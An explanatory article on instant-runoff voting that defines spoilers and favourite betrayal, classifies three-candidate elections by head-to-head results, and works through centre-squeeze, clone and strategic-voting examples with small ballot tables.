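# Favourite betrayal and the spoiler effect in instant-runoff voting: when they arise and how often

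## How instant-runoff voting counts ballots, and what "spoiler" and "favourite betrayal" mean

In instant-runoff voting (IRV), voters elect one person by ranking the candidates in order of preference. If one candidate has more than half of the first preferences, that candidate wins. Otherwise, the candidate with the fewest first preferences is eliminated, and the ballots that ranked that candidate first move to their next remaining choice. This repeats until one candidate has a majority of the ballots still in the count.

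Americans mostly call instant-runoff voting (IRV) "ranked-choice voting", Australians "preferential voting" and the British "the alternative vote", according to the MIT Election Lab. Australia elects its House of Representatives this way, and India its president. In the United States, Alaska and Maine use IRV for statewide races and Hawaii uses it for some special elections. Three counties and 36 cities also use it. Alaskans adopted it in 2020 and have since voted down two repeal attempts, according to *Alaska voters aren't ditching ranked choice voting, top-four primaries* (Lopez, 2026). The November 2026 vote was 53.52 to 46.48 per cent for keeping it, according to the unofficial results in *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election* (Percival, 2026).

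Much of the case for IRV rests on the promises that it ends the "spoiler effect", in which a losing candidate changes who wins, and that people can rank their favourite first without risk. FairVote, an American organisation that campaigns for IRV, has made both promises. Its *To the Spoilers Belong the Victors* says "With IRV, no one plays the spoiler", and its *Correcting the Spoiler Effect* says voters can support their favourite without fear of swinging the election to the candidate they like least. Both promises hold in many elections but fail in some. Telling the cases apart requires exact definitions, and writers on voting do not all use the same ones.

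### Three ways of counting

Under plurality voting, each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins, however small that share is. The best-known American spoiler case happened under this rule. In Florida in 2000, George W. Bush received 2,912,790 votes, Al Gore 2,912,253 and Ralph Nader 97,488, so Bush beat Gore by 537 votes. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Split Cycle*, think it reasonable to assume that if Nader had dropped out, enough of his voters would have turned to Gore for Gore to win. Under IRV, Nader could have stayed in the race. Of the three, he would have been eliminated first, and each of his ballots would have moved to Bush or Gore if the voter had ranked either of them. Cases like this one are the basis for the claim that IRV ends spoilers.

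Approval voting also lets each voter support more than one candidate, but without ranking them. A voter may approve any number of candidates, and the one with the most approvals wins. Approving a second candidate does not reduce the first one's total.

Voters in an IRV election need not rank every candidate, and some places do not let them. Minneapolis, for example, allows three rankings however many candidates stand. When every candidate ranked on a ballot has been eliminated, the ballot is "exhausted" and leaves the count. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) gives figures for a 2020 race for San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. With three candidates left, Engardio had 14,119 votes, Melgar 11,652 and Nguyen 10,855. When Nguyen was eliminated, 6,909 of the Nguyen ballots went to Melgar, 2,251 went to Engardio and 1,695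 were exhausted because they ranked neither. Melgar won by 18,561 to 16,370, which was a majority of the ballots still in the count but only 47.2 per cent of the 39,322 cast.

### An election with 100 voters

Suppose that three candidates, Left, Centre and Right, stand for one office, and that 100 voters rank them as follows.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
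| 39 | Right | Centre | Left |
| 35 | Left | Centre | Right |
| 14 | Centre | Left | Right |
| 12 | Centre | Right | Left |

Right has 39 first preferences, Left 35 and Centre 26. Under plurality voting, Right wins. Under IRV, nobody has a majority, so Centre drops out. Fourteen of Centre's ballots move to Left, who now has 49, and twelve move to Right, who wins with 51.

The winner under approval voting depends on how many candidates each voter approves, which the rankings do not determine. If everyone approves only their first choice, the totals are the same as under plurality and Right wins. If everyone approves their top two, Centre wins with 100 approvals to Right's 51 and Left's 49.

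The rankings also show who would win head-to-head between any two candidates, which is whoever more voters rank above the other. Centre beats Right by 61 to 39, since the 35 Left voters and all 26 Centre voters rank Centre above Right. Centre also beats Left by 65 to 35, and Right beats Left by 51 to 49. Centre is therefore the Condorcet winner, meaning the candidate who beats every other candidate head-to-head. The term is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician.

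Centre loses under IRV because it is eliminated before the last round, which compares only the two remaining candidates. Every voter who does not rank Centre first ranks it second, but IRV does not count the second choices on Left and Right ballots while Left and Right are still in the race. Voting theorists call this pattern a centre squeeze: a Condorcet winner, usually placed between two rivals, is eliminated early because too few voters rank it first.

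Some elections have no Condorcet winner. For example, 100 other voters might rank three candidates as follows: 40 rank them A, B, C; 35 rank them B, C, A; and 25 rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. Each candidate loses to another, which makes this a Condorcet cycle. Cycles matter below because two definitions of a spoiler give different answers in them.

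### What makes a candidate a spoiler

In the example with Left, Centre and Right, Right wins when all three run. If Left withdrew before the election and nobody's opinion changed, the 35 Left voters would have Centre at the top of their ballots, and Centre would beat Right by 61 to 39. This makes Left a spoiler under the most common definition in voting theory, which is a losing candidate whose withdrawal would change the winner if voters' preferences stayed the same. Centre also loses when all three run, but it is not a spoiler, because Right beats Left with or without Centre.

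Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, note that the term has several definitions and choose this one. They explain what is odd about the effect with a story that fits the 100 voters too. Offer these voters Centre or Right, and they choose Centre by a wide margin. Tell them that Left is also available, and they turn Left down, since Left loses head-to-head to both of the others, but now the winner is Right. (Their 2023 paper uses a slightly wider definition, under which a group of losing candidates can be spoilers together.)

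In everyday speech, "spoiler" often has a narrower meaning: a weak candidate with no hope of winning who tips a close race, as many Democrats say Nader did. Whether Left counts as weak depends on the measure. Left has more first preferences than Centre and loses the final round by two votes, so it would not normally be called a fringe candidate. But it also loses every head-to-head contest, which is about as weak as a candidate can be by that measure. A definition of "spoiler" based on weakness therefore needs to specify how weakness is measured.

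FairVote's definition, set out in Hutchinson's *Defining the spoiler effect*, limits the term to vote-splitting, where a majority bloc divides its votes among several candidates and so lets the minority's candidate win. By this definition, the best-known examples used against IRV, Kurt Wright in the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, and Sarah Palin in Alaska's 2022 special election for the US House, were not spoilers. Hutchinson argues that Palin did not split a Republican bloc, because many supporters of the other Republican, Nick Begich, ranked the Democrat Mary Peltola second. Hutchinson considers the withdrawal definition no more than the truism that who wins depends on who runs.

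IRV does prevent vote-splitting in this sense, at least when more than half of the voters rank every member of some group of candidates above everyone outside it. As members of the group are eliminated, those voters' ballots pass to the remaining members, so the last one must end up with a majority. In the 100-voter election, 51 voters rank both Right and Centre above Left, and IRV elects one of that pair, but it elects the one whom 61 voters rank below the other. The claim that IRV ends spoilers is therefore close to true under FairVote's definition and false under the withdrawal definition, and much of the public argument is about which definition to use.

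The truism objection is only partly right. In a three-candidate Condorcet cycle, any rule that counts rankings and decides two-candidate races by majority must produce a spoiler, because whoever wins would lose head-to-head to another candidate, who would win if the third withdrew. But there is no cycle among Left, Centre and Right. A rule that always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one would elect Centre whether or not Left stood, so the spoiler in that election is due to IRV.

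Holliday and Pacuit, who designed a rule of that kind, take the problem with cycles seriously enough to reject the withdrawal definition as a standard for judging voting rules. In their stricter version, a candidate is a spoiler of the sort a rule should prevent if three things hold:

- another candidate would win if the spoiler did not stand;
- more voters prefer that other candidate to the spoiler than the reverse;
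- with the spoiler standing, neither of the two wins.

Left meets all three conditions, since Centre would win without Left and beats Left by 65 to 35. Candidate B in the cycle is a spoiler by the withdrawal definition, because IRV eliminates C and elects A by 65 to 35, but C would beat A if B withdrew. B is not a spoiler by the stricter definition, because B beats C by 75 to 25.

The stricter definition is the better standard for blaming a voting rule. The withdrawal definition is simpler to apply to a set of ballots and requires no judgement about who is weak or which voters form a bloc, so from here on "spoiler" means a losing candidate whose withdrawal would change the winner. The stricter definition can give a different answer when there is a cycle.

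### What favourite betrayal is

Centre can also win if Left stays in the race. Suppose five of the 35 Left voters expect Right to win, so they rank Centre first, Left second and Right third. Right still has 39 first preferences, but Centre now has 31 and Left 30. Left is eliminated, its 30 ballots move to Centre, and Centre wins by 61 to 39, which gives the five voters their second choice instead of their last.

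This is favourite betrayal, which means ranking or voting for another candidate above one's true favourite because that gives a better result. The five voters could not have got the better result while ranking Left first. A ballot with Left at the top counts for Left while Left is in the race, whatever its lower rankings, so it does nothing to keep Centre from being eliminated. FairVote's assurance, as worded, is false here, because ranking Left first helps elect the candidate these voters like least.

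Left voters can also gain by deserting their favourite under plurality voting, but more of them would have to do it. Centre would need 40 votes to beat Right's 39, so fourteen Left voters would have to switch to Centre. Under approval voting, Left voters who want to stop Right can approve both Left and Centre, so none of them has to desert their favourite.

To test whether Left is a spoiler, we change the list of candidates and keep the voters' rankings fixed, whereas to test whether betrayal helps, we change some of the ballots and keep the candidates fixed. People often confuse the two because the same squeeze on Centre can cause both, as it does in the 100-voter election. But one can occur without the other. Voters sometimes gain by ranking a weak rival first so that their favourite meets that rival in the final round, and this can work in an election with no spoiler.

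The requirement that a voting rule never reward favourite betrayal came from election reformers' discussions on mailing lists and websites, not from academic journals. Small (2010), in *Geometric construction of voting methods that protect voters' first choices*, credits the website ElectionMethods.org, where Mike Ossipoff and Russ Paielli had noted that approval voting met the requirement and that no other method they had analysed did. Small was responding to claims that IRV solves the "lesser of two evils" problem, and wrote that they were easy to show false. The examples cited were newspaper articles from 2004 and 2006, one of them co-written by Jesse Jackson.

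Under Small's definition, a rule fails the favourite-betrayal criterion if there is some situation in which a voter can get a better winner only by ranking another candidate ahead of the favourite. If an insincere ballot that keeps the favourite on top would always do as well, the rule passes. The criterion therefore does not require that an honest ballot always be the voter's best choice. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that no reasonable rule using ranked ballots could meet that requirement. Small's example of a rule that passes is antiplurality voting, in which each candidate gets a point from every ballot that does not rank that candidate last. A voter may benefit from insincerely ranking a dangerous rival last, but putting the favourite first never hurts.

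The name "sincere favourite" came from Kevin Venzke, another participant in these discussions. *Sincere Favorite criterion*, a page on the voting-methods wiki Electowiki, describes it as a simplification of the "favorite betrayal criterion" that considers only the ballots cast, not what voters privately want. The rewording was partly meant to fix a practical problem. According to Electowiki's *Favorite betrayal criterion*, Ossipoff's original version left it unclear how to treat a case where a voter could get the best result without demoting the favourite, but only through a complicated strategy that nobody would find. Writers now use the two names more or less interchangeably, and IRV and plurality voting fail under either.

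Small's wording concerns a single voter, while the Left voters acted as a group of five. Other definitions include groups. *Favorite Betrayal*, a short note by advocates of range voting (in which voters score each candidate), says an election exhibits betrayal if "some set of voters" would have done better by not putting their honest favourite on top. The two kinds of definition differ less than they seem to. If the five Left voters switch one at a time, then after four switches Left has 31 first preferences and Centre 30, so Centre still drops out and Right still wins by 51 to 49. The fifth voter's switch then changes the winner on its own.

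A single voter in a real electorate will almost never be in that position, but Small argues that the problem is still real because campaigns and activists also make strategic choices. They have to decide whether to advise like-minded voters to vote sincerely, and that advice can change the result if enough people follow it.

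## When a losing candidate changes the result: the exact conditions

In a three-candidate race, whether any candidate is a spoiler depends only on the order of the candidates by first preferences and on who beats whom head-to-head. In *Ranked-choice voting and the spoiler effect*, a short note in the journal *Public Choice*, Miller (2023) uses these two facts to sort all three-candidate elections without ties into eight types.

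### Eight types of election

In a race between candidates A, B and C, A has the most first preferences and C the fewest. A wins under plurality voting, while IRV eliminates C and holds a final round between A and B. (If A has more than half of the first preferences, the count stops early, but A would win the final round anyway.) If one candidate withdraws, both rules elect whichever of the other two more voters prefer. The head-to-head results therefore determine who wins under IRV and whether a withdrawal changes the winner under either rule.

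Each of the three head-to-head contests can go either way, which makes eight combinations. In six of them, one candidate beats both others and another loses to both. The other two are Condorcet cycles. The order of first preferences does not rule out any of the eight, so C can beat both A and B, and A can lose to both B and C.

| Type | Head-to-head results | Plurality winner | Plurality spoilers | IRV winner | IRV spoiler |
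|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | A beats B and C; B beats C | A | none | A | none |
| 1b | A beats B and C; C beats B | A | none | A | none |
| 2a | B beats A and C; A beats C | A | C | B | none |
| 2b | B beats A and C; C beats A | A | B and C | B | none |
| 3a | C beats A and B; A beats B | A | B | A | B |
| 3b | C beats A and B; B beats A | A | B and C | B | A |
| 4a | A beats B; B beats C; C beats A | A | B | A | B |
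| 4b | B beats A; A beats C; C beats B | A | C | B | A |

The election with Left, Centre and Right is type 3a, with Right as A, Left as B and Centre as C. Left is the spoiler under both rules. The cycle with 40, 35 and 25 voters is type 4a.

### Why plurality has a spoiler wherever IRV has one

Under both rules, a three-candidate election has a spoiler exactly when the winner is not the Condorcet winner. If W wins but X would beat W head-to-head, X would win if the third candidate withdrew, so the third candidate is a spoiler. If W would beat each of the others head-to-head, W still wins whichever of them withdraws, so neither is a spoiler.

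Plurality elects the Condorcet winner only if that candidate is A. IRV elects the Condorcet winner if that candidate is A or B, because both reach the final round and the Condorcet winner beats the other there. If C, who has the fewest first preferences, is the Condorcet winner, C drops out first and someone else wins. IRV therefore has a spoiler when C is the Condorcet winner, or when there is a cycle and so no Condorcet winner.

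A is not the Condorcet winner in any of those elections, so plurality has a spoiler too. In types 2a and 2b, plurality has a spoiler but IRV does not, because B is the Condorcet winner and only IRV elects B. So if voters' rankings are the same under both rules, IRV cannot have spoilers more often than plurality in any collection of three-candidate elections, real or simulated. The size of the difference depends on the collection.

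The cycles matter less than their two rows in the table suggest. Miller notes that they are evidently rare in real elections, and Holliday and Pacuit's stricter definition of a spoiler excludes them. Under that definition, IRV has a spoiler only in types 3a and 3b, and plurality only in types 2a to 3b. The remaining question for IRV is how often the Condorcet winner comes last in first preferences.

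### Which candidates can be spoilers

C is never a spoiler under IRV. Once C drops out, the final round between A and B is the same contest that would have taken place if C had not stood. Under plurality C is a spoiler in four of the eight types. In type 2a, C has the fewest first preferences and also loses to both of the others head-to-head, which is as weak as a candidate can be. Miller puts Nader's Florida campaign here, with Bush as A and Gore as B, and regards such spoilers as the most bothersome kind under plurality. IRV removes them entirely. (Pat Buchanan also stood in Florida, presumably at Bush's expense, but Bush led anyway, so there was no effect to remove.)

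The vote-splitting that IRV prevents occurs in types 2b and 3b, where A wins under plurality although both B and C would beat A head-to-head. B and C are then spoilers for each other. IRV never has two spoilers at once, because only the loser of the final round can be one. In type 2b, IRV elects B, the Condorcet winner, so there is no spoiler.

In type 3b, IRV keeps A out of office, as a majority wants, but elects B even though a majority would rather have C. If A withdrew, C would win, so the spoiler is A, the candidate with the most first preferences. This can never happen under plurality, where that candidate wins. Miller assigns the 2009 Burlington election to this type and Alaska's 2022 special election to type 3a. Hutchinson rejects the word "spoiler" for these cases, and indeed neither Wright nor Palin was a minor candidate.

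With three candidates, a spoiler's own supporters tend to get a winner they like less because the spoiler stood. In type 3b, B has more first preferences than C, but C beats B head-to-head. C can only make up the difference among A's supporters, so more of them must rank C above B than B above C. When A stands, B wins instead of C. The same argument applies to every spoiler in the table, under either rule.

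### Four or more candidates

With any number of candidates, IRV first eliminates the one with the fewest first preferences, and the count then runs as if that candidate had never stood. That candidate is therefore never a spoiler, but the one with the second-fewest first preferences can be.

Suppose that A has 40 first preferences, B 29, C 16 and D 15. C's supporters rank D second and B third, and B's supporters prefer A to D. D drops out first, and all 15 ballots go to B. C drops out next, and those ballots also go to B because D is already out. B then beats A by 60 to 40. If C had not stood, C's 16 supporters would have voted for D, giving D 31 votes. B would have dropped out with 29, and A would have beaten D by 69 to 31. So C, with 16 per cent of the first preferences, is a spoiler.

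The subset result also needs a qualification, because with four candidates IRV can have a spoiler when plurality has none, if we consider only one candidate withdrawing at a time. Suppose that 40 of 100 voters rank P first and R second. The other 60 all rank P last, and 22 of them put Q first, 21 put R first and 17 put S first. If Q, R or S withdraws, that candidate's ballots divide about evenly between the other two.

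Under plurality, P wins with 40 votes, and no single withdrawal changes this because the two remaining rivals get roughly 30 each. IRV eliminates S first, leaving Q with 31 votes and R with 29. It then eliminates R, and Q beats P by 60 to 40. But if P withdraws, R wins with 61 first preferences, so P is a spoiler under IRV.

The exception disappears under the wider definition in Graham-Squire and McCune's 2023 paper, which lets several losing candidates be spoilers together. Q would beat P under plurality if R and S both withdrew. With groups included, the subset result holds for any number of candidates. If plurality has no spoiler, single or joint, its winner still has the most first preferences after any group of losing candidates withdraws. Each round of an IRV count gives the same first preferences as if the eliminated candidates had withdrawn. So the plurality winner never comes last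 in a round, and IRV elects that candidate whichever losing candidates withdraw.

### Centre squeeze on a line

When there is no cycle, an IRV spoiler in a three-candidate race requires a candidate who beats everyone and yet has the fewest first preferences. A model with voters on a line explains how that can happen. Let the voters lie evenly between 0 and 1, from left to right, and let each rank the candidates by distance. Three candidates stand at l, c and r, in that order. Voters to the left of the midpoint between l and c rank the left candidate first, and voters to the right of the midpoint between c and r rank the right candidate first. The shares of first preferences are:

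- left: (l + c)/2
- centre: (r − l)/2
- right: 1 − (c + r)/2

The centre candidate's share depends only on the distance between the two rivals, because moving towards one of them wins as many voters on that side as it loses on the other.

If l = 0.3, c = 0.5 and r = 0.65, the left candidate has 40 per cent of first preferences, the centre candidate 17.5 per cent and the right candidate 42.5 per cent. The centre candidate is eliminated, and the right candidate beats the left one by 52.5 to 47.5. Yet the centre candidate would beat the left one by 60 to 40 and the right one by 57.5 to 42.5. The centre candidate would also be eliminated at any other position between 0.3 and 0.65, because its share would stay at 17.5 per cent and each rival would have at least 30 per cent.

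The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that, on a line, the candidate nearest the median voter beats every other candidate head-to-head. If X is nearer to the median voter than Y, then the median voter and everyone on the other side from Y prefer X, and together they make up more than half of voters. This model has no cycles, so with three candidates IRV can have a spoiler only through a centre squeeze.

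In the simplest case, the centre candidate stands at 0.5 and the rivals stand at a distance d on either side. The centre candidate then receives a share d of first preferences, and each rival receives (1 − d)/2. The centre candidate comes last if d is less than 1/3, which means both rivals stand between 1/6 and 5/6. A centrist is therefore at greater risk from moderate rivals than from extreme ones. Rivals at 0.4 and 0.6 would leave the centrist only 10 per cent of first preferences, although either rival would also be a fairly central winner.

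The squeeze arises because IRV eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places. Grofman and Feld (2004), in *If you like the alternative vote (a.k.a. the instant runoff)*, compare IRV with the Coombs rule, which uses the same ballots but eliminates the candidate with the most last places. When voters and candidates are on a line, only the leftmost or rightmost remaining candidate can be anyone's last choice, so the Coombs rule never eliminates a candidate between them. They prove that it always elects the Condorcet winner in this setting if voters rank sincerely. They also concede that the Coombs rule may tempt more voters to misreport their preferences, since putting a dangerous rival last is an obvious tactic.

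### Why near-identical candidates do not split the vote

The most familiar worry about spoilers concerns similar candidates. *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) begins with a plurality election at school. At 12, Tideman was a candidate for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle and, after a quick calculation, nominated her best friend, Charlotte. Tideman got 13 votes, Michelle 12 and Charlotte 11.

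Tideman defines a set of clones as two or more candidates, but not all of them, such that no voter ranks an outsider between any two members or level with any of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether the winner comes from the set or, when the winner is an outsider, which outsider wins. If Michelle's supporters all ranked Charlotte second and Charlotte's all ranked Michelle second, the two were clones, and plurality is not independent of clones because Michelle would have won by 23 to 13 without Charlotte.

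IRV passes this test. When it eliminates a clone, that clone's ballots go to another clone if one remains, because no voter ranks an outsider between them. The last remaining clone therefore holds every ballot it would have held if only one clone had stood, and the outsiders' totals at that point are the same however many clones stood. At Tideman's school, Charlotte would have been eliminated, and all 11 of her ballots would have gone to Michelle.

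Real candidates are rarely exact clones. Holliday and Pacuit point out that some Florida voters would surely have ranked Bush between Gore and Nader. But a few such ballots make little difference unless the race is close. For example, three candidates could stand on the line at 0.3, 0.64 and 0.66. The two on the right have nearly identical positions, and only the 1 per cent of voters between 0.47 and 0.48 rank the left candidate between them. Under plurality the left candidate wins with 47 per cent, against 35 for the candidate at 0.66 and 18 for the one at 0.64. Under IRV the candidate at 0.64 is eliminated, and the one at 0.66 wins by 52 to 48.

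Independence of clones does not rule out every spoiler, though. In this election the left candidate is one, because the candidate at 0.64 is nearest to the median voter and would win if the left candidate withdrew. The election therefore belongs to type 3b. Tideman's criterion covers the withdrawal of a clone, but does not prevent an outsider's presence from deciding which clone wins. That hardly matters here, because the two clones are so alike. It matters more in the example with rivals at 0.3 and 0.65, where the squeeze moves the winner from 0.5 to 0.65.

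### How far from the centre an IRV winner can be

Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2023) prove in *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting* that if voters are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and at least one candidate stands between 1/6 and 5/6, the IRV winner is also in that range. If no candidate stands there, the one closest to 1/2 wins. The result holds for three or more candidates.

The proof starts at the point in the count when only one candidate, X, is left between 1/6 and 5/6. If X still has rivals on both sides, the nearest ones are more than 2/3 apart, and X gets half of the gap between them, which is more than 1/3 of the voters. At least three candidates remain, so somebody else has less than 1/3, and X survives the round. The same holds in each later round until the rivals on one side have all gone. X is then nearer to the middle than anyone else left and has a majority.

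No narrower zone has this property. If one candidate stands at 1/2 and two others stand at equal distances on either side, just inside 1/6 and 5/6, the middle candidate gets slightly less than 1/3 of the vote and is eliminated. The limiting case is the threshold d = 1/3 from the squeeze calculation. So the theorem rules out extreme winners when a moderate stands, but a candidate at the exact centre can still lose to one who has barely more than a sixth of the voters further out.

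Plurality gives no such guarantee. Tomlinson and colleagues show that a candidate anywhere except the two end points can win under plurality if enough others stand where they split the remaining votes. When they place candidates at random, an IRV winner lies outside the zone only if every candidate does, which has a probability of 1 in 27 with three candidates and 1 in 243 with five. But the plurality winner's position becomes evenly spread over the whole line as the number of candidates grows.

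Grofman and Feld prove that with up to four candidates on a line, IRV elects the Condorcet winner whenever plurality does, but this can fail with five. In their counterexample, the candidates are at 9, 29, 50, 71 and 91 on a scale from 0 to 100. The Condorcet winner, at 50, would win under plurality with 21 per cent of first preferences, while the others have between 19 and 20.5. IRV eliminates the two outermost candidates first, and their ballots raise the candidates at 29 and 71 to 39.5 per cent each. The candidate at 50 still has 21 per cent and is eliminated next.

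The theorem also depends on how voters are distributed along the line. Tomlinson and colleagues extend it to other symmetric distributions, including moderately polarised ones, with a different zone for each. But if more than a third of the voters lie below 1/4 and more than a third lie above 3/4, the effect reverses. A lone candidate at 1/2 facing one candidate at each end would be eliminated, because each opponent would have more than a third of the first preferences. They prove that in such an electorate, if there are candidates far enough out on both sides, one of them must win.

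Atkinson, Foley and Ganz used the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey, to build a one-dimensional model of each American state's electorate, based on how strongly people identified with a party. Most states were polarised in this model, and IRV winners tended to be much further from the median voter than Condorcet winners. When McCune, Jones and colleagues rebuilt the model in *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026), using people's descriptions of themselves as liberal or conservative and letting some voters rank only some of the candidates, this difference largely disappeared.

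This does not mean that incomplete ballots prevent the squeeze. The change occurred partly because Condorcet methods chose less moderate winners when voters left candidates unranked. A voter who ranks only a left-wing candidate may well prefer the centrist to the right-winger, but no counting rule can use that preference because it is not on the ballot.

The guarantee also depends on voters differing along only one dimension. *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg, 2025) shows that when voters differ on two or more independent questions and are spread evenly over a rectangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, no zone smaller than the whole space guarantees a winner from within it. The proof constructs a chain of elections. In the first, a candidate at the centre, who would beat anyone head-to-head, loses. The winner of each election then stands in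 the next and loses, until a candidate from a position that beats nobody wins the last.

Some less regular spaces do have protective zones, so the zones don't strictly require a single dimension. In their 2023 paper, Tomlinson and colleagues defend using a line to describe American politics, arguing that a voter's view on one issue, such as taxes, immigration or abortion, predicts their views on the others remarkably well.

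## When ranking a favourite first backfires: the exact conditions

In the 100-voter election, Left was a spoiler, and five of its supporters could gain by ranking Centre first. With three candidates, a spoiler always creates such an opportunity, but it can also arise without a spoiler.

From here on, A is the IRV winner when everyone votes sincerely, B is the runner-up and C is the candidate eliminated first. The table of eight types lettered the candidates by first preferences instead, which can give a different order. A "B-C-A voter" ranks B first, C second and A third. The conditions below ignore ties.

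### Why only first choices matter with three candidates

*Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2011) measures how often eight voting rules are vulnerable to simple strategies such as "compromising" and "burying". Burying means lowering a strong rival on the ballot to help a candidate ranked above that rival. It can work under rules that give points for every position on the ballot, but it cannot help a voter's favourite under IRV.

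Lieberman and Jones (2026) prove in *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections* that under the single transferable vote, the multi-winner version of IRV, the rankings a voter writes below a candidate can neither help nor harm that candidate.

With three candidates, no group of voters can gain by misreporting their preferences unless at least one of them changes their first choice. If they all keep their true favourite on top, the first-preference counts stay the same, so C is still eliminated and only the ballots of C's supporters transfer. Each of those ballots already goes to whichever of A and B the voter prefers. Reversing A and B would give the ballot to the one the voter likes less, and ranking nobody second would remove it from the count. The second choices of A's and B's supporters have no effect, because A and B are both in the final round.

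Most of the research concerns coalitional manipulation, not favourite betrayal. Durand (2015), in *Towards less manipulable voting systems*, asks whether some of the voters can, by voting strategically, elect a candidate they all prefer to the one who would win if everyone voted truthfully. In a three-candidate IRV election, a group can do this only by betraying a favourite, so coalitional manipulation and favourite betrayal by a group are the same thing.

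With four or more candidates they can differ. Suppose five of the 35 Left voters in the 100-voter election really prefer a minor candidate, Fringe, and rank Fringe, Left, Centre, Right. Fringe drops out first, the five ballots move to Left, and Right wins 51 to 49 as before. If the five voters instead rank Fringe, Centre, Left, Right, then Centre has 31 votes after the first transfer and Left has 30. Left drops out and Centre beats Right 61 to 39. The five voters get their third choice instead of their last while still ranking their favourite first.

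de Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau (2026), in *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV*, use misreports of this kind in one of their proofs, where some of the manipulators keep their favourites first and swap only lower choices. When a study counts coalitional manipulation with four or more candidates, its figure is therefore an upper limit on how often a group could gain by favourite betrayal.

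### Why a spoiler always makes betrayal worthwhile for someone

A three-candidate IRV election has a spoiler only when the winner would lose head-to-head to another candidate. A beats B in the final round, so if there is a spoiler, C must be the candidate who would beat A. More than half of the voters then rank C above A: those who rank C first and those who rank the candidates B-C-A.

If all the B-C-A voters rank C first, C wins in the first round with more than half of the first preferences, and these voters get their second choice instead of their last. This strategy is called compromise, in which voters move their second choice to the top so that this candidate wins. The B-C-A voters' ballots now count for C, as they would if B, the spoiler, had withdrawn, so these voters have undone the spoiler effect even though B is still running.

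Usually only some of the B-C-A voters need to switch, just enough to lift C out of last place. If B is then last, C meets A in the final round and wins. If A is last, the winner is B or C, and B-C-A voters prefer either of them to A. The number of switches needed to lift C above B is slightly more than half the difference between their first-preference totals, so five were enough in the 100-voter election.

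The proof also covers Condorcet cycles. In the earlier cycle, with 40 A-B-C voters, 35 B-C-A voters and 25 C-A-B voters, A wins under IRV. If six B-C-A voters rank C first, C has 31 first preferences and B has 29, so B drops out and C beats A by 60 to 40. On sincere preferences, C would lose to B by 75 to 25, whereas in a centre squeeze the compromise elects the Condorcet winner, a better result for the electorate as a whole as well as for the voters who compromise.

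### Two elections where betrayal pays without a spoiler

Now suppose that A would beat C as well as B, so that A is the Condorcet winner and there is no spoiler. A group that wants to elect X instead must keep A out of the final round, because A would beat X there. A majority of voters prefer A to X, and none of them are in the group, since everyone in it prefers X to A. They therefore vote sincerely and would elect A in a final round against X.

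The group therefore has to make A drop out first. It cannot reduce A's first preferences, because A's supporters already have the winner they want and will not join. It can only rearrange the other ballots so that B and C each have more first preferences than A. This is possible only if A has less than a third of all first preferences.

These two elections meet that condition, and each has 100 voters.

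| Ranking | Push-over election | Compromise election |
|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 31 | 0 |
| A-C-B | 0 | 30 |
| B-A-C | 40 | 26 |
| B-C-A | 0 | 15 |
| C-A-B | 29 | 29 |

In the push-over election, B has 40 first preferences, A has 31 and C has 29. C drops out, all 29 ballots move to A, and A beats B by 60 to 40. A would also beat C, by 71 to 29. But if three of B's supporters rank C first, B has 37 first preferences, C has 32 and A has 31. A drops out, all 31 ballots move to B, and B beats C by 68 to 32.

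In this strategy, called push-over, voters rank a weak rival first so that their favourite meets that rival in the final round and wins. B loses with 40 first preferences but wins with 37. Voting theorists call such reversals monotonicity failures. *Closeness Matters* (Miller, 2012) describes both forms, in which gaining first preferences can make a candidate lose or losing them can make a candidate win.

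In the compromise election, B has 41 first preferences, A has 30 and C has 29. C drops out and A beats B by 59 to 41. A would also beat C, by 56 to 44. If two of the B-C-A voters rank C first instead, B has 39, C has 31 and A has 30. A drops out, A's 30 ballots move to C, and C beats B by 61 to 39, so the B-C-A voters get their second choice instead of their last.

The five Left voters compromised by knocking out their own favourite so that Centre could face Right and win. B's supporters also compromise here, but they must keep B in the race and knock out A, because C would lose to A. C then wins, although 56 of the 100 voters prefer A to C.

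In both elections, a few of B's supporters switch to C, which puts C ahead of A. A is eliminated, and A's ballots then decide the contest between B and C. A's supporters rank B second in the push-over election, so the voters who switched get their favourite, but they rank C second in the compromise election, so C wins.

All of these betrayals work if the voters only swap B and C on their ballots. They therefore meet Lieberman and Jones's narrow definition of favourite betrayal, in which a voter swaps the favourite with one other candidate and changes nothing else.

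### Exactly when a group can gain

When A would beat both rivals, the same reasoning gives exact conditions. A group can elect B if, and only if, two things hold:

- A has less than a third of the first preferences;
- A's first preferences plus the number of A-C-B voters come to less than half of the electorate.

To knock A out, C needs slightly more first preferences than A has, and in the final round C also receives the A-C-B ballots. B wins only if C's first preferences and those ballots add up to less than half the vote. The A-C-B voters count twice in this sum, because they are also among the first preferences that C must exceed. In the push-over election, the two amounts are 32 and 0.

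Electing C requires three things:

- A has less than a third of the first preferences;
- C's supporters and the B-C-A voters together outnumber A's supporters;
- the A-B-C voters, plus either A's first preferences or the number of B-A-C voters, whichever is larger, come to less than half of the electorate.

Only C's supporters and the B-C-A voters are willing to help C, so together they must be able to lift C above A. In the final round, B has its own ballots plus those of the A-B-C voters. B's own ballots must slightly outnumber A's first preferences, or A would not be eliminated, and they include every B-A-C ballot because those voters prefer A to C. In the compromise election, 44 voters are willing to help C, against A's 30 first preferences, and B can have as few as 31 votes in the final round.

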